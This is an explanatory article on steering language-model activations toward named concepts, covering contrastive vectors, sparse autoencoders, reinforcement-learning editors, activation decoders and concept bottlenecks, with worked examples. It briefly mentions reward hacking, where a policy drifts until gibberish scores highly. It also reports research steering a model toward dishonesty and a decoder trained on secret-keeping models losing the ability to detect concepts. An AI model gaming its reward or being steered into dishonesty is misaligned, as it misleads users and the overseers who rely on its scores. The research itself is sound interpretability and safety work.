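# Steering language model activations toward named concepts with reinforcement learning and meta-learning

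## What it means to steer a model's activations toward a concept

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing the numbers it computes while it runs. The model's weights, which are set during training, and the user's prompt stay the same. The researcher alters an intermediate result, and the rest of the computation continues from the altered value. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a third way of adapting a model, alongside fine-tuning, which changes the weights, and prompting, which changes the input. One practical advantage is that removing the edit restores the original model.

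The edit usually targets something people have a word for, such as honesty, politeness or bulleted lists. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 130 papers on the wider field and describes a two-step pipeline in which researchers find out how the model represents a concept, then use that to change the representation on new inputs. It uses "concept" broadly to cover behaviours, tasks, pieces of knowledge and personality traits. Early methods mostly computed the edit with simple arithmetic, while newer ones learn it, either from a score on the model's answers or by training on so many concepts that a new one needs little or no extra training.

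### The activation and the edit

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google used in much of this research, has 26 layers and represents each token with 2,304 numbers. Each layer computes an update to the token's vector and adds it to that vector. This running vector is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation. After the last layer, a linear map called the LM head (RLHF Book, *Definitions & Background*) gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

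The basic edit is a single addition:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at some layer, v is the steering vector, and α is a number that sets the strength. All later layers use h′ instead of h. Because the layers also pass information between token positions, an edit at one token can affect later tokens.

An invented model with only two numbers per activation shows the arithmetic. The model will end a letter with either "Cheers" or "Regards", and its output layer uses the first number as the score for "Cheers" and the second as the score for "Regards". With h = (2, 1), the softmax gives "Cheers" 73% and "Regards" 27%. Let v = (1, 3) be a vector for formality. Adding v at strength α = 1 changes the activation to (3, 4) and raises "Regards" to 73%. At α = 0.5 the activation is (2.5, 2.5), and the two words are equally likely. A negative strength steers away from formality, so α = −1 gives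 (1, −2) and raises "Cheers" to 95%.

The vector in this example also slightly raises the score for "Cheers", which is unintended. Real models have the same problem on a larger scale. Ostermann and colleagues note that models often store several concepts in overlapping directions, so an edit aimed at one attribute can disturb others. In a real model, v also passes through further layers before it affects the output scores. Those layers transform it in ways no one can work out by hand, so the only way to learn what an edit does is to run the model with it.

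### Making a vector by contrast

The simplest way to find v is to compare two sets of texts, one with the concept and one without:

v = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it)

In the two-number model, suppose two formal letters produce the activations (1, 4) and (3, 4), with mean (2, 4), and two casual ones produce (0, 1) and (2, 1), with mean (1, 1). Subtracting the casual mean from the formal mean gives (1, 3), the vector used above. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets share, such as topic or grammar, but any other difference between them remains in the vector along with formality. If the formal letters all happen to be longer, the vector will partly represent length as well.

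Wehner and colleagues use honesty as an example of the method. A researcher instructs the model to be honest on some inputs and to lie on others, records the activations, and subtracts one set from the other. The best-known versions differ mainly in how many examples they use. Turner and colleagues introduced Activation Addition in 2023, which takes the difference between the activations for two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". Contrastive Activation Addition, from Rimsky and colleagues in 2024, averages over many positive and negative examples, and Ostermann and colleagues describe the resulting vectors as more robust.

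Steering of this kind relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model encodes a concept as a direction among its activations. Ostermann and colleagues assume only that approximately linear structure is common and stable enough for adding a direction to the activations to work in practice. They do not think the hypothesis has to hold for every concept, layer and model.

A vector can also be learned by optimisation instead of computed by subtraction. Wehner and colleagues describe an approach from Cao and colleagues (2024) that starts with pairs of desired and undesired outputs and adjusts v until the desired ones become more likely. The resulting vector is still the same for every input.

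### Sparse autoencoders

A contrastive vector requires someone to name the concept first and then collect texts for it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reverses the order. It is a small separate network that finds a large dictionary of directions in the activations without any labels, and the names come afterwards. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, give the standard form, which in slightly simplified notation is

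f = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = Df + c

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies the activation h by a matrix E, adds a vector b, and applies ReLU, which replaces every negative entry with zero. The output f has one entry per feature, and there are more features than entries in h. The second line is the decoder. Each column of the matrix D is one feature's direction. The decoder multiplies each direction by its entry in f, sums them, and adds a constant vector c. The result ĥ should be close to h.

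Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term adds up the sizes of the feature activations, which encourages the network to reconstruct each activation from as few features as possible, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. If the dictionary holds three directions of length one, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the network could write the earlier activation (3, 4) as 3 of one axis plus 4 of the other, at a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 of the diagonal direction alone, at a penalty of 5λ. Both reconstructions are exact, so training favours the diagonal for its smaller penalty. Other designs enforce sparsity more directly. *LangFIR* (2026) describes two: Top-K, which keeps only the K largest entries of f, and JumpReLU, which keeps an entry only if it exceeds a learned threshold. Gemma Scope, the public set of SAEs for the Gemma-2 models,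 uses JumpReLU.

Any direction in the dictionary can serve as a steering vector. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) adds a feature's decoder direction to the activation, as in h′ = h + αv. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) instead clamps the feature by setting its entry in f to a chosen value k. This moves the decoded activation by (k − fᵢ) times the feature's direction, where fᵢ is the entry's old value. Clamping therefore barely changes the activation on tokens where the feature is already near k, whereas addition applies the same shift to every token.

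Features don't come with names, so another language model usually labels each one after reading texts on which the feature is most active. The label summarizes when the feature is active, and it may be a poor guide to what happens when someone increases the feature's activation. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes this as the difference between an "activation regime" and a "causal axis".

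### Learning from a reward

Reinforcement learning can search for an edit that helps with a given task, which tokens to apply it to, and how strong to make it, provided the model's answers can be scored. A contrastive vector or a dictionary of features doesn't determine these choices. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) defines the basic terms for language models, and they carry over to steering with little change. The state is what the editor observes, for example the activation at the current token. The action is the edit it makes. The policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the reward is a number that scores the result. In *Control Reinforcement Learning* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026), the state is the residual stream at one layer, the action is a choice of SAE feature to amplify, and the reward on multiple-choice questions is 1 for a right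 answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Reinforcement learning suits this problem because the score often arrives only after a whole answer. A solution to a maths problem is right or wrong at the end, and that result doesn't show which of several hundred edits made the difference. Supervised learning would need the correct edit for each token, which nobody knows. The policy usually can't be trained by tracing the score back through the text either, because picking a token is a discrete step that ordinary gradients can't pass through, and the scorer may be a person or a program that returns only a number. Reinforcement learning instead tries different edits, scores the resulting answers, and makes the edits from the better answers more probable.

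Training needs a point of comparison to judge which edits are better. Suppose the letter-writing model produces four letters under four different edits, and a reader marks them 9, 8, 8 and 7 out of 10. If training reinforced each edit in proportion to its mark, it would push all four up by nearly the same amount and learn very slowly which was best. Subtracting a baseline, in this case the average mark of 8, gives +1, 0, 0 and −1. Training then makes the best edit more likely and the worst less likely, and leaves the other two unchanged. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a baseline makes the updates more stable by reducing the variance of the gradient estimates, though it does not reduce the variance of the rewards themselves.

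The advantage of an action is how much better it turned out than the expected result from that state. In the version that Cho and colleagues use, a second network, the critic, learns to predict the reward V(s) from the state s, and the advantage is

A = r − V(s)

where r is the reward received. The simplest update moves the policy's parameters along the average of A × ∇ log π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s and ∇ marks the direction in parameter space that raises it fastest. Actions with a positive advantage gain probability and the others lose it. Every edit in a long answer still shares the one final reward, useful edits and useless ones alike, so it can take many sampled answers to tell them apart.

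Some papers use the name "reinforcement learning" for a procedure that lacks most of this. Ferrao and colleagues call their method Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning, but they train its editor on a fixed dataset of answer pairs, with one answer in each pair marked as preferred and the other as rejected. Their training loss, SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization), raises the model's average log-probability per token on the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, up to a margin. The edited model generates no answers during training, so there is nothing to score and no advantage to compute. Because the answers are fixed text, ordinary gradient descent is enough. This kind of offline training saves the compute needed to generate and score new answers, but the editor gets no feedback on what the edited model writes. It can therefore do well on the pairs while the model's output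 gets worse.

### Two further definitions

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far an edit has moved the model's output probabilities. With P for the edited model's probabilities and Q for the original's, KL(P‖Q) is the sum, over all possible next tokens x, of P(x) × log(P(x)/Q(x)). It is zero when the two agree exactly, and it grows quickly when the edited model favours tokens that the original made improbable. In the sign-off example, with natural logarithms, it is 0.12 at α = 0.5, 0.46 at α = 1 and 1.07 at α = 2. Reinforcement learning often includes a KL penalty in the objective because a reward model, a network trained to imitate human scores, is reliable only on the kind of text it was trained on. A policy that drifts too far can produce gibberish that scores highly, which is one form of reward hacking. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024)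 maximises the average of (1 − β) × reward − β × KL, where β, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the penalty.

Meta-learning is training on many tasks so that a new one needs little or no further training. *Meta-learning as a principle for human-like visual representations* (2026) describes a learner that acquires reusable strategies by repeatedly training on new tasks from a broader family. Many versions have two nested loops, as in *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), where the inner loop trains on individual tasks and the outer loop improves something that all the tasks share. For steering, each concept is a task. The inner loop can be avoided by using a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the parameters of an intervention on another network. In *HYPERSTEER*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) train one that takes a written description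 of the desired behaviour and produces a steering vector, so a new concept needs only one run of the hypernetwork and no new training.

### Three aims that papers run together

"Steering toward a concept" can mean at least three things, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another. A model might, for example, decide on loan applications and write to the applicants.

A bank might want an editor that acts only on model features with labels such as "income" or "debt" and logs what it changes. This restricts only the form of the edit, so the reward can still be plain accuracy, as in much of the work by Cho and colleagues. The labels are for people who read the log afterwards.

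Making a named concept appear in the output is a different goal. The bank might want every letter to discuss debt, whatever the decision, and it could check this by reading the letters. Sun and colleagues work on this problem. One of their example instructions asks for output in C/C++ syntax, and a judge model scores whether the text follows the instruction, still answers the user and is fluent. The steering vector itself does not have to be interpretable.

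The most demanding goal is to make the decision depend on named concepts, so that the bank could truthfully tell an applicant that it refused the loan because of debt. Changing the model's representation of debt should then change the decision where debt matters, while changing its representation of the applicant's surname should not. A readable log does not establish this dependence, because it can accurately record which feature the policy amplified and still be a bad explanation of why the answer changed. For example, on grade-school maths problems with Gemma-2 2B, Cho and colleagues found that amplifying a feature labelled "emotional relationships" corrected speed calculations, while amplifying one labelled "mathematical notation" failed on some arithmetic.

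Researchers disagree somewhat about how much a successful edit proves. Wehner and colleagues list causal verification among the field's strengths, because if changing a representation changes the output as expected, that is a reason to think one has found the right representation. Ostermann and colleagues warn that modifying behaviour does not mean one has captured the underlying reasoning. If adding a vector makes answers more honest, Wehner and colleagues are right to count that as evidence. But it leaves open whether the unedited model uses that direction when it answers, and whether "honesty" is the best name for everything the vector does. I think the warning matters more than the evidence when the claim is about a decision.

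Another response is to build named concepts into the model from the start. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, whose architecture lets a user add, suppress and combine learned concepts while the model runs. The user doesn't have to search for a direction that represents a concept, but still needs a separate test to determine whether a particular decision depends on that concept.

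### From hand-built vectors to learned editors

Ostermann and colleagues trace activation steering back to image generators, in which researchers found directions that changed a facial expression without retraining. In 2017, Radford and colleagues found a counterpart in text, a "sentiment neuron" whose value they could fix to make generated text positive or negative. Contrastive vectors followed in 2023, and by 2024 researchers were also optimising vectors from preferences and steering with SAE features. In nearly all of this work, a person still chose the concept and the strength, and applied the same edit to every input.

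AutoSteer, a prototype from late 2024, used reinforcement learning to make part of that choice. Jeremias Ferrao built it at a hackathon held by Apart Research, an AI safety organisation, and the interpretability company Goodfire; *Apart Hackathon* (2024), a post by another participant, is dated 25 November. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, played noughts and crosses, moving second against a perfect opponent, so its best possible result was a draw. The policy took the board as input and set 20 strengths, each between −0.2 and 0.2, for 20 SAE features that Ferrao had picked because they related to the digits 1 to 9, the names of the squares. The reward was +10 for an optimal move, −2 for a weaker one, −5 for an illegal one and −10 for an unreadable reply.

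After about 200,000 training steps, the model's share of draws over 500 games rose from 12.8% to 19.2%, but it still lost about four games in five. In one position where only square 7 avoided defeat, the policy strongly amplified a feature for the number seven. The method was meant to produce readable edits like this, but the policy also amplified features with no visible connection to the board.

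Cho and colleagues point to the small set of available actions as the limitation of this early work. Later editors had far more options. In June 2025, HyperSteer generated vectors from written descriptions. That September, Ferrao and colleagues replaced the game with human-style preferences and the 20 chosen features with a full SAE dictionary. In February 2026, Control Reinforcement Learning used rewards again, with a policy that takes the activation as input and picks a feature for each token.

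## Choosing the concepts and the place to intervene

Before training an editor, researchers have to choose what will represent the concept inside the model, because the editor can't compute with a word like "honesty" itself. There are four main options.

| What stands for the concept | Data it needs | Who supplies the label | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A direction learned from labelled examples | Tens to thousands of labelled prompts per concept | The researcher, beforehand | It picks up whatever else separates the examples |
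| An SAE feature | A large body of unlabelled text, once per model and layer | Usually another language model, afterwards | It has several meanings, or no feature matches the concept |
| A question put to a decoder | Thousands of question-answer pairs, once per model | The researcher, in wording the question | The decoder gives a fluent wrong answer |
| A concept built in during training | Concept labels on the training text | People for small sets, language models for large ones | The list omits the concept, or information bypasses it |

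### Labelled examples and dictionary features

Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, replace the difference of means with a trained predictor. They label each prompt 1 if it belongs to the concept and 0 if it does not, record the activation at its last token, and fit a nonlinear predictor of the label at every layer. For each example i they then compute gᵢ, the gradient of the prediction with respect to the activation, and average over the n examples:

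M = (1/n) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ

The concept vector is the top eigenvector of M, the direction to which the prediction is most sensitive on average. The method then refits the predictor, using M to give the important directions more weight, and repeats the process. With a linear predictor whose weights are (1, 3), every gradient would be (1, 3), and the eigenvector would point in that direction. Computing M and refitting the predictor matter when the useful direction differs from one example to the next.

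Beaglehole and colleagues needed as few as 64 labelled prompts per concept, and the prompts did not have to come in matched pairs. They steered instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B toward dishonesty, Shakespearean English, and both at once. They also report steering some concepts on which earlier contrastive methods failed. Even with a better predictor, the vector still includes length if length helps to predict which letters are formal.

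With an SAE, the researcher has to search the machine-written labels for a suitable feature. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Guide Labs objects that a direction can be statistically prominent without matching any idea a person would recognise. The company offers this as an argument for the design of its rival approach, Steerling-8B, but it did not test SAE features against its own concepts.

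### Asking a decoder about the activations

*LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024) trains one language model, the decoder, to answer questions in ordinary words about the activations of another, the target. The main target is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, and the decoder starts as a copy of it.

The training data consist of short dialogues in which the assistant follows an instruction, such as pretending to be a pirate. OpenAI's o1-preview wrote the instructions and, for each one, a neutral user message and a reply that obeyed the instruction. It also wrote questions and answers about the behaviour, such as "How will the assistant speak?" with the answer "Like a pirate." The full set has 16,732 items covering goals, personas and facts supplied in the prompt.

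For each item, the researchers run the target on the dialogue and save its activations at layer 15. They insert these at the decoder's input in place of placeholder tokens, add the question, and fine-tune the decoder to make the written answer more probable. They sometimes withhold the instruction's activations and supply only those of the later text, because otherwise the decoder could learn just to copy the instruction's words. Attention has carried some information from the instruction into the later tokens, so the decoder has to learn to extract it from there.

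The trained decoder can answer questions that were not in its training set. It named a country's currency 86.9% of the time from the activations of a phrase mentioning the country. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations for that one task, was right 17.7% of the time. A probe did better than the decoder at identifying the positions athletes play, with 75.9% accuracy against 65.2%.

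To steer, the researcher writes a question together with the desired answer and computes a loss:

L(h) = −log p(answer | h, question)

Here p is the probability that the decoder gives to the answer. Backpropagation through the decoder yields the gradient of L with respect to the activation h, and a small step against the gradient makes the answer more probable:

h ← h − η∇L(h)

where η is the step size. Because the answer is fixed text, this needs no reinforcement learning.

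Suppose a decoder for the letter-writing model from the previous section answers "formally" with the same probability that the model gives to "Regards". At h = (2, 1) that probability is 27%, and the gradient of the loss is (0.73, −0.73). One step with η = 1 moves the activation to (1.27, 1.73) and raises the probability to 61%. The next step is about half as long, because the gradient shrinks as the probability rises. A fixed steering vector would have added the same amount both times. In a real decoder, the direction of the step also changes with the activation, so the edit can steer toward concepts that no single direction captures.

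Pan and colleagues let the gradient continue backwards into the target to train a LoRA, a small set of added weights, in layers 0 to 15, rather than running this procedure for every prompt. The edited model then runs without the decoder, which takes much less compute. Because their steering results come from changed weights, they are only indirect evidence about editing activations.

Those results are mixed. On pairs of sentences that differ in whether they contain a stereotype, the share in which the model favoured the stereotype fell from 64.3% to 60.9%, where 50% would mean no overall preference. The sentiment test used a five-point scale, and the main comparison method trained weights to imitate adding a steering vector. LatentQA was better than that method at turning positive openings negative (2.41 against 2.52) but worse at turning negative openings positive (2.83 against 3.19). Plain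 prompting scored 2.80 on the latter task.

The decoder can also introduce errors. Pan and colleagues warn that it may learn to hallucinate, because nobody has ground-truth descriptions of activations to train it on. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes the training and evaluation of earlier decoders as narrow, and it uses more varied training data and tests far from the training tasks. But *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a decoder on the activations of models that keep a secret word in a guessing game can make it unable to detect particular concepts. The gradient from such a decoder would be a poor guide for steering toward those concepts, even if the decoder still answered other questions well.

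### Concepts built into the model

A concept bottleneck makes a model first predict named concepts and then compute its answer from them, usually as a weighted sum. Koh and colleagues proposed the design for image classifiers in 2020. A person can overwrite a concept value and see how the answer changes.

*Tuning-Free Accountable Intervention for LLM Deployment* (Tan, Peng and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to text classification with a system called CLEAR. In its restaurant-review dataset, human annotators marked four concepts (food, service, ambiance and noise) as positive, negative or unknown. For each concept, a router selects a few small subnetworks, called experts, to process the review. If the router's choice and the concept prediction are both uncertain, meaning spread over many options, CLEAR treats the prediction as a likely error and activates more experts for that review without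 changing the weights. This intervention corrects a judgement about a named concept rather than making a model write about one.

The bottleneck slightly lowered performance on the restaurant reviews. With the T5 model, CLEAR scored 81.30 on macro F1, a measure of classification accuracy that weights all classes equally, against 82.65 for ordinary fine-tuning. Activating extra experts on the doubtful cases raised the score to 82.14, although the paper's ablation gives 81.80 for what appears to be the same setting. Activating every expert on every review lowered it to 78.81. On film reviews, CLEAR scored 80.63 without the extra experts, against 79.87 for fine-tuning, but that test set held only 50 reviews.

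Steerling-8B applies the bottleneck to a general language model with 8 billion parameters. It is a diffusion model, which fills in masked positions block by block instead of writing strictly from left to right. Just before the LM head, a concept module splits the activation into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The first part, k, is a weighted sum of the directions of named concepts. The second, u, is the same kind of sum for concepts that the model learned without labels, and ε is the remainder. Since the LM head is linear, each token's score splits exactly into the same three parts. The split would be exact even if the concepts contributed nothing, because ε would make up the difference. Guide Labs therefore trains the module to keep ε small, and reports that 87.6% of the score's magnitude passes through concepts. That figure combines named and unnamed concepts, so we can't tell from it how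 much of a prediction depends on the named ones.

Language models did nearly all the labelling. A 24-billion-parameter Mistral model tagged 44 million short passages, producing about 14 million distinct tags. Guide Labs grouped these into 80,000 clusters, discarded about 17,000 incoherent ones, had the Mistral model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates, leaving 33,732 labels. A smaller model then applied these labels to the whole training corpus.

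These labels mark passages, while the model computes concepts token by token. Guide Labs connects the two by calculating the probability that a concept appears at least once in a passage:

p(passage) = 1 − Π(1 − pₜ)

where pₜ is the predicted probability at token t. Three tokens at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 give 0.64. Training compares this number with the passage's label, which leaves the model free to decide which tokens carry the concept.

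It is harder to determine how much the module reduces general ability. Guide Labs trained small models with and without it and concluded that it adds a small offset that stays fixed as models grow. But the module made up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model, compared with 4% at 8 billion parameters, so these small models are a poor basis for extrapolation. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, ahead of Llama 2 7B at 48.2% and behind Llama 3 8B at 60.0%. Both Llama models used at least twice as much training compute and also differ from Steerling-8B in data and architecture, so the comparison does not isolate the module's effect.

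Building concepts into the model also did not make it reliably steerable. After the main training run, injection worked poorly for less frequent concepts, and roughly a third never became active at any strength. A judge model scored the outputs from 0 to 2 for the concept and for quality, and the harmonic mean of the two averages was 1.02 for steering, compared with 1.16 for putting the concept in the prompt. Guide Labs concluded that steering worked poorly because the model had not been trained with injected concepts, so it added short phases that injected concept directions and trained the model to respond. In a controlled comparison on the same data, these phases raised the steering score from 1.09 to 1.19. Nguyen had earlier reported a score of 1.00 on 100 concepts, under a different protocol.

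### When the name is wrong

Each of these options names something in the model, and the name can be wrong in several ways. For example, a single direction may have more than one meaning. Guide Labs found this when it suppressed a concept for academic and commercial publishing. Subtracting the direction made words such as "Publisher" less likely, as intended, but it also promoted unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints", which pointed the opposite way. The company's remedy is to lower only the scores of tokens aligned with the concept. This works at the output, where each token's alignment is known, but there is no such list of side effects for an edit in an earlier layer.

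The dictionary may also lack the concept. Steerling-8B's list reflects the text it came from, so 38% of its concepts belong to science, while only about 80 labels describe tone and 8 relate to alignment. It includes suitable concepts for steering toward landlord-tenant disputes, but may have none for reducing flattery. Using the nearest available label instead changes what the experiment tests, so collecting a few dozen labelled examples of the intended concept is usually safer.

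Finally, people may not accept a machine-written label. A second language model is a weak check because it may wrongly accept the same fluent phrase for the same reasons. Guide Labs ran a better test with human annotators, who saw the words most associated with each of 100 concepts, without the label, and judged whether they formed a recognisable idea. The words did so in 55% of responses and were incoherent in 17%. Annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing who had written them. The machine labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 for the name of a similar but different concept. So the labels generally describe the associated words well, at least in this small sample, but they may not describe what amplifying the concept does.

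### What a good match requires

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, give a formal account of when a human name fits a machine variable. They imagine a person with a set of knobs, one for each concept the person understands, who turns one knob at a time and watches the machine's variables. The person can transfer the name "formality" to a variable if turning the formality knob moves it in an understandable way. In slightly simplified notation, each machine variable Mⱼ must have the form

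Mⱼ = μⱼ(G, N)

where G is a single human concept, N is independent noise, and μⱼ is a function that meets two conditions:

- With G held fixed, Mⱼ stays the same however the other concepts change.
- As G increases, the average value of Mⱼ always rises or always falls.

The vector contaminated by length fails the first condition because the reading along it goes up when someone lengthens a letter without changing its formality. The second condition is needed to rule out a variable that depends on formality alone but reads 0.2 for a casual letter, 0.9 for a neutral one and 0.4 for a formal one. A person turning that variable up could not predict whether the letter would become more formal or less. Marconato and colleagues conclude that separating concepts from one another, which researchers call disentanglement, is not enough for interpretability.

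Violating the first condition leads to concept leakage, in which a variable carries information that its name does not cover. In one example, a model learns "shape" and "size" from fully labelled pictures, yet another program can use these variables to predict an object's position better than chance. Accurate labels do not prevent leakage, and a test that only compares predicted concepts with their labels will not detect it, because a variable can match its label and still carry extra information. Marconato and colleagues prove that perfectly aligned variables have no leakage.

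The definition allows several machine variables to match the same human concept. This is harmless for someone interpreting the model, since every copy has the right name. It is more troublesome for steering, because an edit to one copy may leave the others unchanged. The definition is also relative to a person. A doctor and a patient have different vocabularies, so a label that suits one may mean nothing to the other.

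*Learning Interpretable Concepts* (Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) examines whether concepts can be identified from data. It defines a basic concept as a direction a in a hidden representation Z, with the inner product ⟨a, Z⟩ giving the degree to which an input has the concept. It proves that, under certain assumptions, including the linear representation hypothesis, n such concepts can be recovered from about n + 2 datasets, each filtered for different concept values. Recovering the whole representation would take far more. The concepts are recovered only up to a shift and a rescaling, so a researcher could find the direction for "formality" but not the size of one unit of it, and would still have to set the strength of an edit by experiment.

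### Choosing a layer

The direct way to choose a layer is to try each candidate and keep the one that scores best on held-out data. Pan and colleagues tested 25 pairings of a layer to read from in the target model and a layer to write to in the decoder. When they inserted activations at the decoder's layer 0, test loss was 1.165 for activations read from the target's layer 0, 1.013 for layer 15 and 1.067 for layer 30. They suggest that middle layers hold the richest information about meaning.

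Linear probes can guide the choice of layer with less computation, since they don't require generating any text. The researcher trains one probe per layer to predict the concept's label and picks the layer whose probe is most accurate. A single layer may not contain all the relevant information, though. When Beaglehole and colleagues detected hallucinations from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, combining all layers gave 93.8% accuracy on their largest dataset, against 92.8% for the best single layer. On a dataset with only 50 test items, the best single layer was more accurate, at 70.2% against 66.7%, but the margins of error there were over 5 points.

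Both procedures select the layer where a concept is easiest to read, which may not be the best layer for controlling it. LatentQA suggests that these layers can differ. Its decoder learned to read only layer 15, yet steering worked better when Pan and colleagues took gradients from each layer up to 15 in turn. A sweep meant for steering should therefore edit each layer and score the resulting text. Testing five strengths at each of Gemma-2 2B's 26 layers means 130 settings, so it makes sense to narrow the candidates with a probe first.

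The sweep has to vary strength along with the layer because an edit of fixed size has different effects at different depths. This is partly because the residual stream usually grows as each layer adds its update. Models such as Llama and Gemma rescale the stream at the input to each layer, so the size of the edit relative to the activation matters more than its absolute size. For example, an edit of length 5 at right angles to the activation turns an activation of length 10 by 27 degrees, but turns one of length 100 by only 3 degrees.

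The remaining layers also transform the edit. For a small edit at layer ℓ of a model with L layers, ignoring other tokens and the final rescaling, the change in the output scores is roughly

αW(I + J_L)⋯(I + J_{ℓ+1})v

where W is the LM head, I is the identity matrix and each J describes how one layer's update responds to a change in its input. An edit at the last layer passes through W alone. An earlier edit passes through every factor in between, and each can amplify it, cancel it or turn it toward something else. Early edits therefore have more opportunity to influence the computation, and their effects are harder to predict.

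Guide Labs corrects for part of this. It sets each concept's strength to τ / max(e·W_y), where e is the concept's unit-length direction, W_y is the LM head's row for token y, and τ is a target shared by all concepts. If one direction raises the logit of its most-affected token by 0.5 per unit of strength and another by 2, a target of 4 gives them strengths of 8 and 2. The formula accounts for the LM head but not the layers before it. Steerling-8B also adds the direction at every layer from a chosen starting layer onward, so starting earlier makes the total edit larger at the same nominal strength.

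## Optimising a steering vector from a reward

To optimise a steering vector from a reward, the researcher supplies a way to score the model's answers. Contrastive examples, dictionary labels and decoder questions all start from a description of the concept. The vector starts as all zeros, and training adjusts it until the edited model's answers score higher, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights. The language model is the policy and its actions are tokens. In Control Reinforcement Learning, a separate policy picks a feature to amplify.

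### The gradient for an activation

Suppose a researcher adds a vector v to the activations. Let π(y) be the probability that the edited model answers a given prompt with the text y, and let R(y) be the reward for that answer. The average reward is

J(v) = Σ π(y) R(y)

where the sum runs over all possible answers. Changing v changes the probabilities but not the reward of any particular answer, so the gradient with respect to v is

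∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y)

The second step uses the identity ∇π = π ∇log π to turn the sum into an average over the model's own answers. The researcher can estimate this average by sampling, without passing a gradient through the scorer.

The same derivation with the model's weights in place of v gives the update for ordinary reinforcement learning. Both methods compute the gradient by backpropagation. When only v is trained, the weights stay frozen and the optimiser stores and updates thousands of numbers instead of billions.

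The gradient is easiest to write for an edit just before the LM head. If w_y is the LM head's row for token y, and p_k is the edited model's probability for token k, then

∇log π(y) = w_y − Σ p_k w_k

This vector points from the probability-weighted average row toward the row of the sampled token. For an edit in an earlier layer, backpropagation carries the difference back through the layers in between. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the gradient for a vector shared by all positions is the sum of the gradients at each position.

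Training then repeats four steps:

1. Sample K answers from the edited model.
2. Score each answer.
3. Subtract from each score a baseline, the average score of the other K − 1 answers. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Multiply each answer's advantage by its ∇log π, average over the K answers, and move v a small step in that direction.

The baseline does not bias the estimate, because ∇log π averages to zero over the model's own answers. Each answer's baseline leaves out that answer's own score, which keeps the baseline independent of the answer. Using the plain average of all K scores instead gives the same direction but multiplies the step size by (K − 1)/K. Each update changes what the edited model writes, so the next update needs new answers.

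### One step by hand

In a small example, the model has three tokens, A, B and C, whose LM head rows are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The activation is (0, 0), so every token scores 0 and has probability 0.333, and the average row is (0, 0.333). The model samples two one-token answers, A, which earns a reward of 1, and B, which earns 0.

With two samples, each answer's baseline is the other's reward. A therefore has an advantage of 1 and B of −1. Subtracting the average row from each token's own row gives ∇log π, which is (1, −0.333) for A and (0, 0.667) for B. The update direction is

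½ × [1 × (1, −0.333) − 1 × (0, 0.667)] = (0.5, −0.5)

A step of size 1 makes v = (0.5, −0.5). The scores become 0.5 for A and −0.5 for both B and C, which raises the probability of A from 0.333 to 0.576 and lowers the others to 0.212 each. The model never sampled C, but C loses as much probability as B because its row points the opposite way from A's.

Two samples give only a rough estimate of the gradient. If C also earns 0, the exact gradient is (0.33, −0.11), so this step went too far on both axes, especially the second. If the model had sampled A twice, both advantages would have been zero and the vector would not have moved.

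The KL divergence from the original probabilities after this step is 0.123. We can estimate it with less computation by halving the variance of the changes in the tokens' scores (0.5, −0.5 and −0.5) under the original probabilities. The variance is 0.222, so the estimate is 0.111. This estimate is based on the Fisher information matrix, which steering methods use to limit how much an edit changes the model's probabilities.

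### Why a contrast can miss the decision

*Policy Gradient Steering* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2026) shows how a gradient can produce an edit that a contrast does not. The experiments cover policies for a gridworld, chess and football, but no language models. In the gridworld, a small network that receives only the agent's current square as input has learned to move the agent from a start to a goal by an upper or a lower route. The task is to make the network choose one of these routes more often.

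Suppose the researcher records one walk along each route. The network computes the same activation h at the start square on both walks, because they have not yet diverged. The contrastive vector at the point of decision is therefore h − h = 0. Averaging over the whole walk gives a nonzero vector, but the difference comes entirely from squares that the policy reached after choosing. This vector reflects the result of the choice, so adding it at the start square need not change which route the policy chooses.

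The gradients for two outputs can differ even when their activations are the same. In the three-token model, the activation is (0, 0) whether the model writes A or B next, so subtracting one activation from the other gives a zero vector. But ∇log π is (1, −0.333) for A and (0, 0.667) for B, and that difference is enough to favour one over the other.

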